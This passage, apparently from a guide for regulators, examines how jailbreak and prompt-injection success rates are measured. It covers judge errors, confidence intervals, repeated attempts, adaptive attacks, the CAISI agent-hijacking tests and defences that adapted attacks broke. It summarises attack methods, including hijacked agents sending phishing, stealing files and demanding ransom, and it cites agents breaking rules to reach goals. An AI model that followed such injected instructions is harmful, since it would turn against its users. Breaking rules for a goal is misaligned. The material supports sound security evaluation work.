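The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set. A judge that always answered "failed" would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes. About 35% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge recorded were false. A provider's judge may record fewer false successes than these if the model mostly gives flat refusals, which are easy to recognise.

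*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Human reviewers checked 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. A different version of StrongREJECT came second in Mu's comparison, with about 90% accuracy on one set and 93% on the other.

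The way the responses were selected probably explains part of this difference. People checked only responses that one judge had already flagged, so the sample included many cases that are easy to get wrong and none of the successes that the judge missed. Even so, the two studies together are a good reason not to treat a judge's accuracy on one set of responses as evidence of its accuracy on another.

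False alarms also accumulate when testers count the best of many attempts. With an FPR of 0.02 and 50 attempts at each goal, the judge would record a success on 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, of the goals even if every attempt failed, assuming that its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar effect with Best-of-N, an attack that can try thousands of variations on a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack until the researchers corrected for false alarms, which made it the weakest. Some of the 0.83 that the Microsoft researchers got by resampling may also be due to false alarms.

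Many companies test their models with scanners, programs that send a stock of attack prompts and automatically calculate the success rates. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a popular free scanner. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's judges check for fixed words or patterns, such as a typical refusal phrase. The researchers then had a language model judge the same responses.

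The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category named "Misleading", they disagreed on 97%. A company could therefore report nearly opposite results for that category just by changing the kind of judge.

Erez and colleagues used another language model as a verifier to find out which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, it agreed with the language-model judge 89% of the time and with Garak's judges 72% of the time, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The agreement rates depend on the accuracy of the verifier, which matched the labels of one human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses. The disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on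 the verifier, and it matters more to anyone who receives a scanner's report. Replacing all of Garak's judges added only about $5 to the cost of a scan, so expense is a weak reason for a company to keep them.

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how large the errors are. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a method in which people label a small sample of outputs, and the testers use the labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. They then adjust the failure rate they are willing to accept:

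adjusted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

If a regulator would tolerate a true success rate of 1%, they should accept a reported rate of up to 2.88% from the judge in the earlier example. Because successes are rare, a random sample of 100 responses might contain only one real success, which isn't enough to estimate how many the judge misses. People may therefore have to label far more responses than the provider expected.

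### The Resilience Gap

Some testers report the difference between two rates. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, does this in a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the procedure. They send a model 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of hazard and calculate the share of responses that a judge considers safe. They then apply a series of known jailbreaks to each prompt, send the altered prompts to the model and calculate the share again with the same judge. The "Resilience Gap" is the first share minus the second:

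Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

"Resilience" here means only resistance to jailbreaks, and the benchmark doesn't test recovery. Across 39 open-weight text models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%.

A safe rate of 60% under attack could mean that the jailbreaks worked or that the model would have answered many of the prompts anyway. The gap helps separate the two because it compares that rate with a baseline, the safe rate on the unaltered prompts. Both rates are based on the same original prompts, so an odd choice of prompts affects both.

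But the gap alone doesn't show how often a model answers safely. A model whose safe rate falls from 99% to 79% has the same gap as one whose rate falls from 60% to 40%. In Goel and colleagues' results, sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.9%. The gap was small because the models gave unsafe answers to about 41% of the plain prompts. A developer could also shrink the gap by making its model less safe in ordinary use. The benchmark therefore reports both rates as well as the gap, and a regulator should want all three.

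The average also hides differences between jailbreaks. The benchmark gives each one equal weight, although two had a large effect and at least one had almost none. Adding weak jailbreaks makes the strong ones count for less in the average, but a real attacker would use the strong ones. Goel and colleagues state that their grades are not an assessment of risk, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

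The judge's errors may not cancel out in the subtraction. On a set of 921 items that the researchers had altered with the attack techniques, the judge passed 17.1% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that false-alarm rate, it would have marked at least 29.7% of the responses in the baseline test as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It marked only about 20%, so it evidently raises fewer false alarms on answers to plain prompts. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the judge doing worse under attack, and not from the models. MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

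### What a report must state

When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed published work, they found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. A provider that wants a regulator to rely on its pass rate should state:

- The unit, and both of the numbers behind the percentage. It should also list what it left out or counted by default, such as duplicates, crashed runs and attempts that nobody judged.
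- How many attempts the testers made at each goal, and how they combined the results. From the same data, the provider can report both the share of attempts that failed and the share of goals that no attempt achieved.
- The criterion for success, in the wording the testers used, including how they treated partial successes.
- Where the goals came from, with a random sample of the prompts or test cases.
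- The version of the system, its settings and the safeguards that were active.
- Who or what the judge was, and its TPR and FPR on responses from this system under these attacks, with people checking some of the recorded failures as well as the successes.
- For tests of a model's behaviour, the pass rate on the same requests without any attack.
- What the attacker gained in each successful attack. The provider had only 10, so this should take a few pages at most.

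The provider should also keep every prompt, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting a faulty rate afterwards is often infeasible without very detailed records. With those records, an auditor can recalculate the 98% by goal or have a different judge assess the same 500 responses.

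## How much a high pass rate proves

Even with a clear unit and a reliable judge, the provider's 500 attacks are a sample of those it could have run. Another 500 from the same source would probably have produced a slightly different number of successes against the same system. A regulator therefore needs to know how far the 2% attack success rate could be from the true rate.

### The interval around 98%

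A confidence interval describes this uncertainty. For 10 successes in 500 attempts, the 95% interval is roughly 1.0% to 3.7%. If the true success rate were 3.7%, a test of this size would produce 10 or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.0%, the test would produce 10 or more only about 2.5% of the time. If many testers calculated their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

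As a pass rate, the interval is 96.3% to 99.0%. Successful attacks cause the harm, and nearly four times as many succeed at a pass rate of 96.3% as at 99.0%, so the interval is less precise than it sounds. If attackers send the model 10,000 prompts a day of the kind tested, the provider should expect about 200 successful attacks a day, though anything from 100 to 370 would be consistent with the test.

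The provider's other figure, 1.2 million attempts last quarter, does not imply that 2% of them, or 24,000, succeeded. The provider stopped all 1.2 million, and many of them may not have been prompts. The regulator needs a separate estimate of how many attacks of the tested kind the system will face.

More testing narrows the interval, but slowly. With 40 successes in 2,000 attempts, the estimate is still 2% and the interval is 1.4% to 2.7%, so four times as many attempts roughly halved the width. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample, not the judge's errors.

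### Clean results

A test with no successes still leaves room for a success rate above zero. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean attempts, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean attempts. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from any other rate below the bound.

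In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reported testing an agent that uses a web browser against prompt injections written by professional red-teamers. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, the attacks failed in all 129 test environments, at ten attempts each. The Decoder reported the result under the headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection."

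If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment tend to go the same way. If each environment counts as one trial, the bound is 2.3%, so an agent that met 1,000 comparable situations might fail in as many as 23. With auto mode on, Claude Opus 4.8 had failed only once in its 1,290 attempts, so chance could easily explain the drop to zero. The improvement without auto mode is much more convincing, since attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5.

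In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in a test of computer use (operating software through its graphical interface) when it could reason at length before acting. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer hard enough for the model and planned to develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported computer-use results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could also reason at length. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. The difference may come from the model, the attacks or both. Either way, a customer who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the risk in the later test.

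### Attempts that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Testers often break this assumption to save work. They write a few templates, such as "pretend you are a character who would answer this", and have a program fill each one with different requests and wordings. If the model has learned to resist a template, most variants of that template will fail.

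Suppose that 1,000 attempts come from 10 templates, with 100 variants each. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and they estimate how many independent observations the data are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 92 independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 the equivalent is about 20, and with ρ at 1 it is 10. If all 1,000 fail, the upper bound is 0.3% when the attempts are independent and 26% when results are identical within each of the ten templates. So a provider can easily add attempts without learning much more about its system.

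Opus 5's computer-use results show how strong the clustering can be. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Fifteen attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts were treated as independent, the confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.3% to 0.9%. But the test covered only 14 different scenarios, and the confidence interval for the share in which the attacker succeeds, based on 1 in 14, runs from 0.2% to 34%.

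Other tests with large samples may have the same problem. Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate for attacks against Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. Each result in its chart came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with up to 100 per environment, so each probably covered a few dozen environments. A regulator should ask how many distinct templates or scenarios a test used and how the successes were spread across them.

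The interval also holds only if the tested attacks resemble future ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when testers typed them directly into the chat, and worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. The invented provider might have run 450 direct attacks with 1 success and 50 attacks through documents with 9. Its overall pass rate would still be 98%, but its pass rate for document attacks would be 82%. Real attackers favor routes that work, so after a few days they would mostly be sending documents.

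### Ranking two systems

Suppose a board is choosing between two products. In a test of 100 attacks on each, 2 succeeded against one product and 5 against the other. The 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rates are 0.2% to 7.0% and 1.6% to 11.3%, which overlap heavily. Overlap alone doesn't show that the difference could easily be due to chance, but a direct calculation does. If the two products were equally secure and seven attacks succeeded in total, a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen about 44% of the time.

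The board therefore has almost no evidence about which product is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2% and 5%, testers would need roughly 600 independent attempts on each. They would need fewer if they ran the same attacks on both products and examined those where the results differed.

Clustering also matters in Anthropic's coding test, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.31% against Claude Sonnet 5, or about 45 and 25 successes in 8,000. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 7 against Sonnet 5. Chance would produce that gap about 20% of the time if the two sets of results were independent. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as somewhat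 less robust than Sonnet 5 in this test, which may be true, but the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests.

Some of the differences in the same results are hard to explain except as noise. Anthropic's probes inspect material for injected instructions before the model acts on it, so they shouldn't make the model easier to attack. Yet Claude Mythos 5 failed in 8 coding scenarios without the probes and 11 with them. In the computer-use test, the attack success rate against Opus 5 without extended reasoning rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with the probes on. This was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, a difference Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise. A provider wanting to report quarterly progress could find a change of this size in almost any pair of tests.

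### When attackers try again

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the provider's 2% success rate, an attacker would have an 18% chance of success within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 100.

Measured rates usually rise more slowly than this. The security firm Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from attacks that expert red-teamers refined in an open competition, keeping those that worked on several models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports the figures from Anthropic's published chart. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about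 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred.

The gap arises because some scenarios are much weaker than others. The weak ones fail early, and the attacker makes the later attempts on scenarios that rarely or never fail. In an extreme case, 10% of scenarios fail 47% of the time and the rest never fail. The attacker's success rate is also 4.7% at one attempt, but it reaches 10% after about ten attempts and stays there.

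Opus 4.5 was somewhere in between. The table compares its measured rates with four invented systems, all of which have the same success rate at one attempt:

| Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.5, measured | All scenarios fail 4.7% of the time | 10% fail 47% of the time, the rest never | 63% fail 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 61% fail 7.7% of the time, the rest 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
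| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 10% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not reported | nearly 100% | 10% | 63% | 76% |

The last two systems both fit the measured rates closely, but in one, 37% of scenarios are completely safe, while in the other, the remaining 39% are very hard to break but not impossible, and an attacker with 10,000 attempts at each would break nearly all of them. Three measured points can't show which is closer to the truth, so a provider that reports rates for up to 100 attempts has given little evidence about what would happen with 10,000.

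A single-attempt rate can also hide differences between models. In the same chart, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were one percentage point apart at one attempt (8.3% and 7.3%) but 13 points apart at a hundred (85.6% and 72.4%). Willison concluded that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the results no longer separated one model from the next. Its replacement builds on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, and uses 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios. Together with the coding tests, it gives these rates:

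| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Success rate with repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% within 200 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, new benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

All the Claude figures are for models with extended reasoning and without added safeguards. In coding, Opus 5 had a per-attempt pass rate of 99.4%, but an attacker with 200 attempts broke 13 of 40 scenarios. With the probes on, that fell to 4. The two coding rows don't show that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.5, because the attacks may have changed between the tests. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also calls for some caution, because Anthropic published it and tested other companies' models through their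 public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

Both companies have released newer models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. OpenAI's September *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no success rate or number of attempts for this claim and refers readers to the full system card. A regulator who received only that claim couldn't tell whether the success rate of attacks had fallen from, say, 20% to 15% or to 1%.

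The weight the repeated-attempt rate deserves depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its test permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection each time they try. That is a fair point about someone who has to send 200 suspicious prompts from one account, but it applies less to prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions on a public web page once and wait for thousands of agents to read them. Those encounters aren't independent. An injection that fails against one agent will probably fail against most others running the same model, and one that works may work against many before anyone notices.

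### Forecasting rare failures

A model that answers billions of prompts will receive some that are more effective at making it fail than any in a test of a few hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

An ordinary test records only whether each attack succeeded. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses, but it takes less compute to pick one specific harmful response and calculate, from the model's internal probabilities, how likely the model is to produce it.

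The forecast depends on how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, suggests that under certain assumptions:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

C and c are constants for a given model, behaviour and source of prompts. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers.

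For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one response each, would almost certainly find no failures, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would succeed about once in every 60 tries.

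To check the method, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. On four models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

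A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error was a factor of about 50. The method was too optimistic 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest. This gives regulators a reason to distrust forecasts that providers base on average behaviour. Most of the experiments predicted the probability of one specific response, which is easier to measure than whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

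*Estimating Tail Risks*, a more recent paper, reports a similar success on an easier problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, or 7,725 in total. The researchers estimated the risk of each query in 30% of this set and used the results to forecast the worst query in the other 70%. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

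1 − F^n

The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds. But the new set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and a provider may need to forecast for a million times as many queries as it tested. If paraphrases of the same query ended up in both sets, the new queries were also more similar to the test queries than they appear.

Extrapolation can fail even when the statistics are sound. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. A small test may also contain no example of the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures, and the forecast won't account for prompts of that kind. The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who don't adjust to the model's responses. A forecast could therefore be accurate for months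 of ordinary traffic, then become useless once someone publishes a new jailbreak.

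## Known attacks and attacks adapted to the system

A confidence interval covers only attacks like those in the test, so the regulator also needs to know where the provider's 500 attacks came from. The testers may have run a fixed list, such as prompts that had worked on earlier models. Or they may have used adaptive attacks, which they develop against one system by watching how it responds and changing what they try.

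Known attacks and attacks adapted to the system can give very different results for the same model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used both on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed templates that disguised harmful requests in a few standard ways succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%). An automated attacker that rewrote its prompts after reading the model's replies succeeded on 667 of 7,826 requests (8.5%). Part of the gap arises because the first rate is per attempt, with six templates tried on each request, while the second is per request, with one search that could include many prompts. Counted per request, the templates succeeded on at most about 1%.

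### Why a fixed list loses value

Developers can use any list of attacks they can obtain, including a public one, to train a model or a filter to recognise those attacks. The pass rate on the list then rises whether or not the system has become harder to attack in other ways. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has over-learned its training examples is still of some use on new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that security can't rely on this, because real attacks will inevitably differ from the examples.

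Attackers also have no reason to keep to the list. If a known prompt fails, they can reword it or try something else.

Tests that use old lists of attacks eventually stop distinguishing secure systems from insecure ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in early prompt injection benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A provider that reports a near-perfect score on one of those benchmarks today has probably only matched other leading models.

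### The CAISI hijacking tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of adapting attacks in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting agent hijacking (prompt injection aimed at an agent). Developers have since released many stronger models, so the rates are out of date, but the test design is still good.

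CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with a set of tools for the agent. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and some of the data it reads while working contains instructions for a malicious one. If the agent completes the malicious task, the hijacking has succeeded. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and extending the framework, adding malicious tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending out a user's files in bulk.

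The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace and tested them on other Workspace tasks it had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, lowering the pass rate from 89% to 19%.

Setting some tasks aside matters because testers who keep adjusting an attack to one task may exploit a quirk of that task. The 81% is evidence that the attack was reusable. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about where an agent is running.

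CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, sending a stranger a two-factor login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's five largest files before demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57%, but was well above that for some tasks and well below it for others.

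The average gave a harmless email as much weight as a ransom demand. Blocking only the email could have lowered the average by up to 20 percentage points while leaving the serious risks unchanged. The script was the most worrying attack because it often worked and could make many others possible. Stealing files in bulk worked less often, but a single success could be very damaging.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As in the repeated-attempt tests of Claude, some attacks must have failed on nearly every attempt. For an attacker who can easily retry, 80% is probably the more realistic figure.

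### The 2026 prompt injection competition

A small team of testers may miss attacks that a crowd would find. In a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, 464 participants broke all 13 models at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. Real attackers usually know less and face more defences, and Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. That claim seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker,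 or one with more than three weeks, might have succeeded more often.

The rates also depend on how participants divided their time, since they could switch freely between models and scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could choose a target by reputation, but participants could still notice which models were easy to break. A prize for each success would draw people to weak models, while a large bonus for breaking a strong model would draw them to that one.

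Repeated submissions also affect the results. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a participant who found a working attack could change a few words and use it again. One participant's template, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked a little more secure.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they had evidently not run out of attacks that worked. A provider could therefore not use the low rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 as evidence that few weaknesses remained. Participants broke that model in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

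### Rankings and transfer

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute success rates as measures of security in real use. The ranking of the models is more useful, because it stayed largely stable during the competition and the number of attackers, between 130 and 160 for most models, had no clear relation to the success rate.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, which removed the effect of participants choosing their targets. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come last in the competition, did slightly better than two other models, at 45% compared with 51% and 53%. A buyer can reasonably rely on the gap between the top and bottom of such a ranking, but not on the order of adjacent models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also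 suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model for an agent.

The replay also showed that attacks transfer unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus 4.5.

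A likely explanation is that strong models have learned to resist simple tricks. An attack that still beats one must exploit something the training didn't remove, perhaps a weakness in how language models in general follow instructions, which weaker models share. An attack on a weak model may need only a simple trick that strong models resist. Some of the transfer may also have occurred because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample.

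It therefore matters to the regulator which models the provider's 500 attacks had already beaten. Resisting 98% of them would be impressive if they had recently beaten the most resistant models available, but a strong model would be expected to resist nearly all of them if they had beaten only older or weaker models.

### Defences that failed and defences that held

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests comes from Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work, such as an automated search or an attacking model that learned by trial and error. Their attacks succeeded more than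 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives an automated adaptive test may therefore still fail against people. The researchers think a good test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

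Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, so they allowed themselves a large amount of computing power and sometimes full knowledge of the defence. Their success rates above 90% therefore don't predict what ordinary criminals would achieve. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Later work has found similar failures with much less effort. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with an attacker that revised each attack over only six rounds and was told only how often the attack had worked. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter, in a different setup that gave their attacker the filter's confidence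 scores. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive" attacks therefore means little unless it states the attacker's budget and the feedback the attacker received.

Ma and colleagues also found that a defence can look effective because the model it protects already resists the attack. In one of their tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence added, so any defence would have looked excellent on that model.

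The defences that held up best worked outside the model. A filter has to recognise an attack, so an attacker can reword it until the filter misses it. Systems such as CaMeL and ROPE instead track where information came from and stop untrusted material from triggering important actions, however it is worded. Progent checks each action against a set of permissions. All three kept the success rates of adapted attacks low. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of five models it caused the largest loss in the agent's ability to do legitimate work. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

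Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, caution that confidence in out-of-band defences rests mostly on fixed benchmarks, as did confidence in earlier defences that failed. In their small test, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 45% to 27%. An attack they adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the unadapted attack, and they acknowledge that it may have been a poor attack. They used one weak model and one attack template, and their company builds security tools of this kind.

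The table gives success rates from these studies. They used different models and attackers, so only the two rates within a row are comparable.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to help the model tell the user's instructions from other material | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
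| PIGuard | Filters the material the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions, partly using a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | Checks actions against permissions | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

A perfect result can also come from how the test is scored. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, though one lasted 277 rounds of ten attacks each. A filter that blocked any response containing text from the instructions allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, alone or with other defences. But the test's judge checked for much the same text as the filter, so both could have missed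 a secret leaked in altered form. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells testing tools.

The length of the test also mattered. After 25 rounds, none of the added defences had allowed all three secrets to leak. A provider that stopped testing then could have reported that every defence had prevented a full leak.

### What fixed tests are good for

Testers can repeat fixed tests exactly and with little effort, so these tests are well suited to catching regressions, where an update makes something worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, measuring how often agents broke rules while pursuing a goal, without any attacker. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four, in one case by almost 23 percentage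 points.

Franco found that Fable 5.1 may be less resistant to jailbreaks than Fable 5, the model it updated. On matched attacks, the success rate was 5.8% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Most of the rise came from one-step attacks, which reworded a request persuasively once, without any feedback from the model. Their success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, although Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Replaying the saved prompts from the earlier test would have removed that doubt for the one-step attacks.

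A fixed test is expensive to build, though cheap to run afterwards. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent more than 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in computing credits building the one described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. It simulates over 50 environments, including copies of Gmail and PayPal, and testers can reset each one to the same starting point and replay an attack. The researchers had optimised the attacks against a stand-in agent. Even the most resistant agent they tested failed about 25% of the time, so a fixed list of attacks can be a hard test while the attacks are new.

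Failing a fixed test is also stronger evidence about a system's security than passing it. A well-known attack that works is a serious problem because anyone can copy it, while passing shows only that the provider has dealt with the known attacks it was tested against.

### When a result expires

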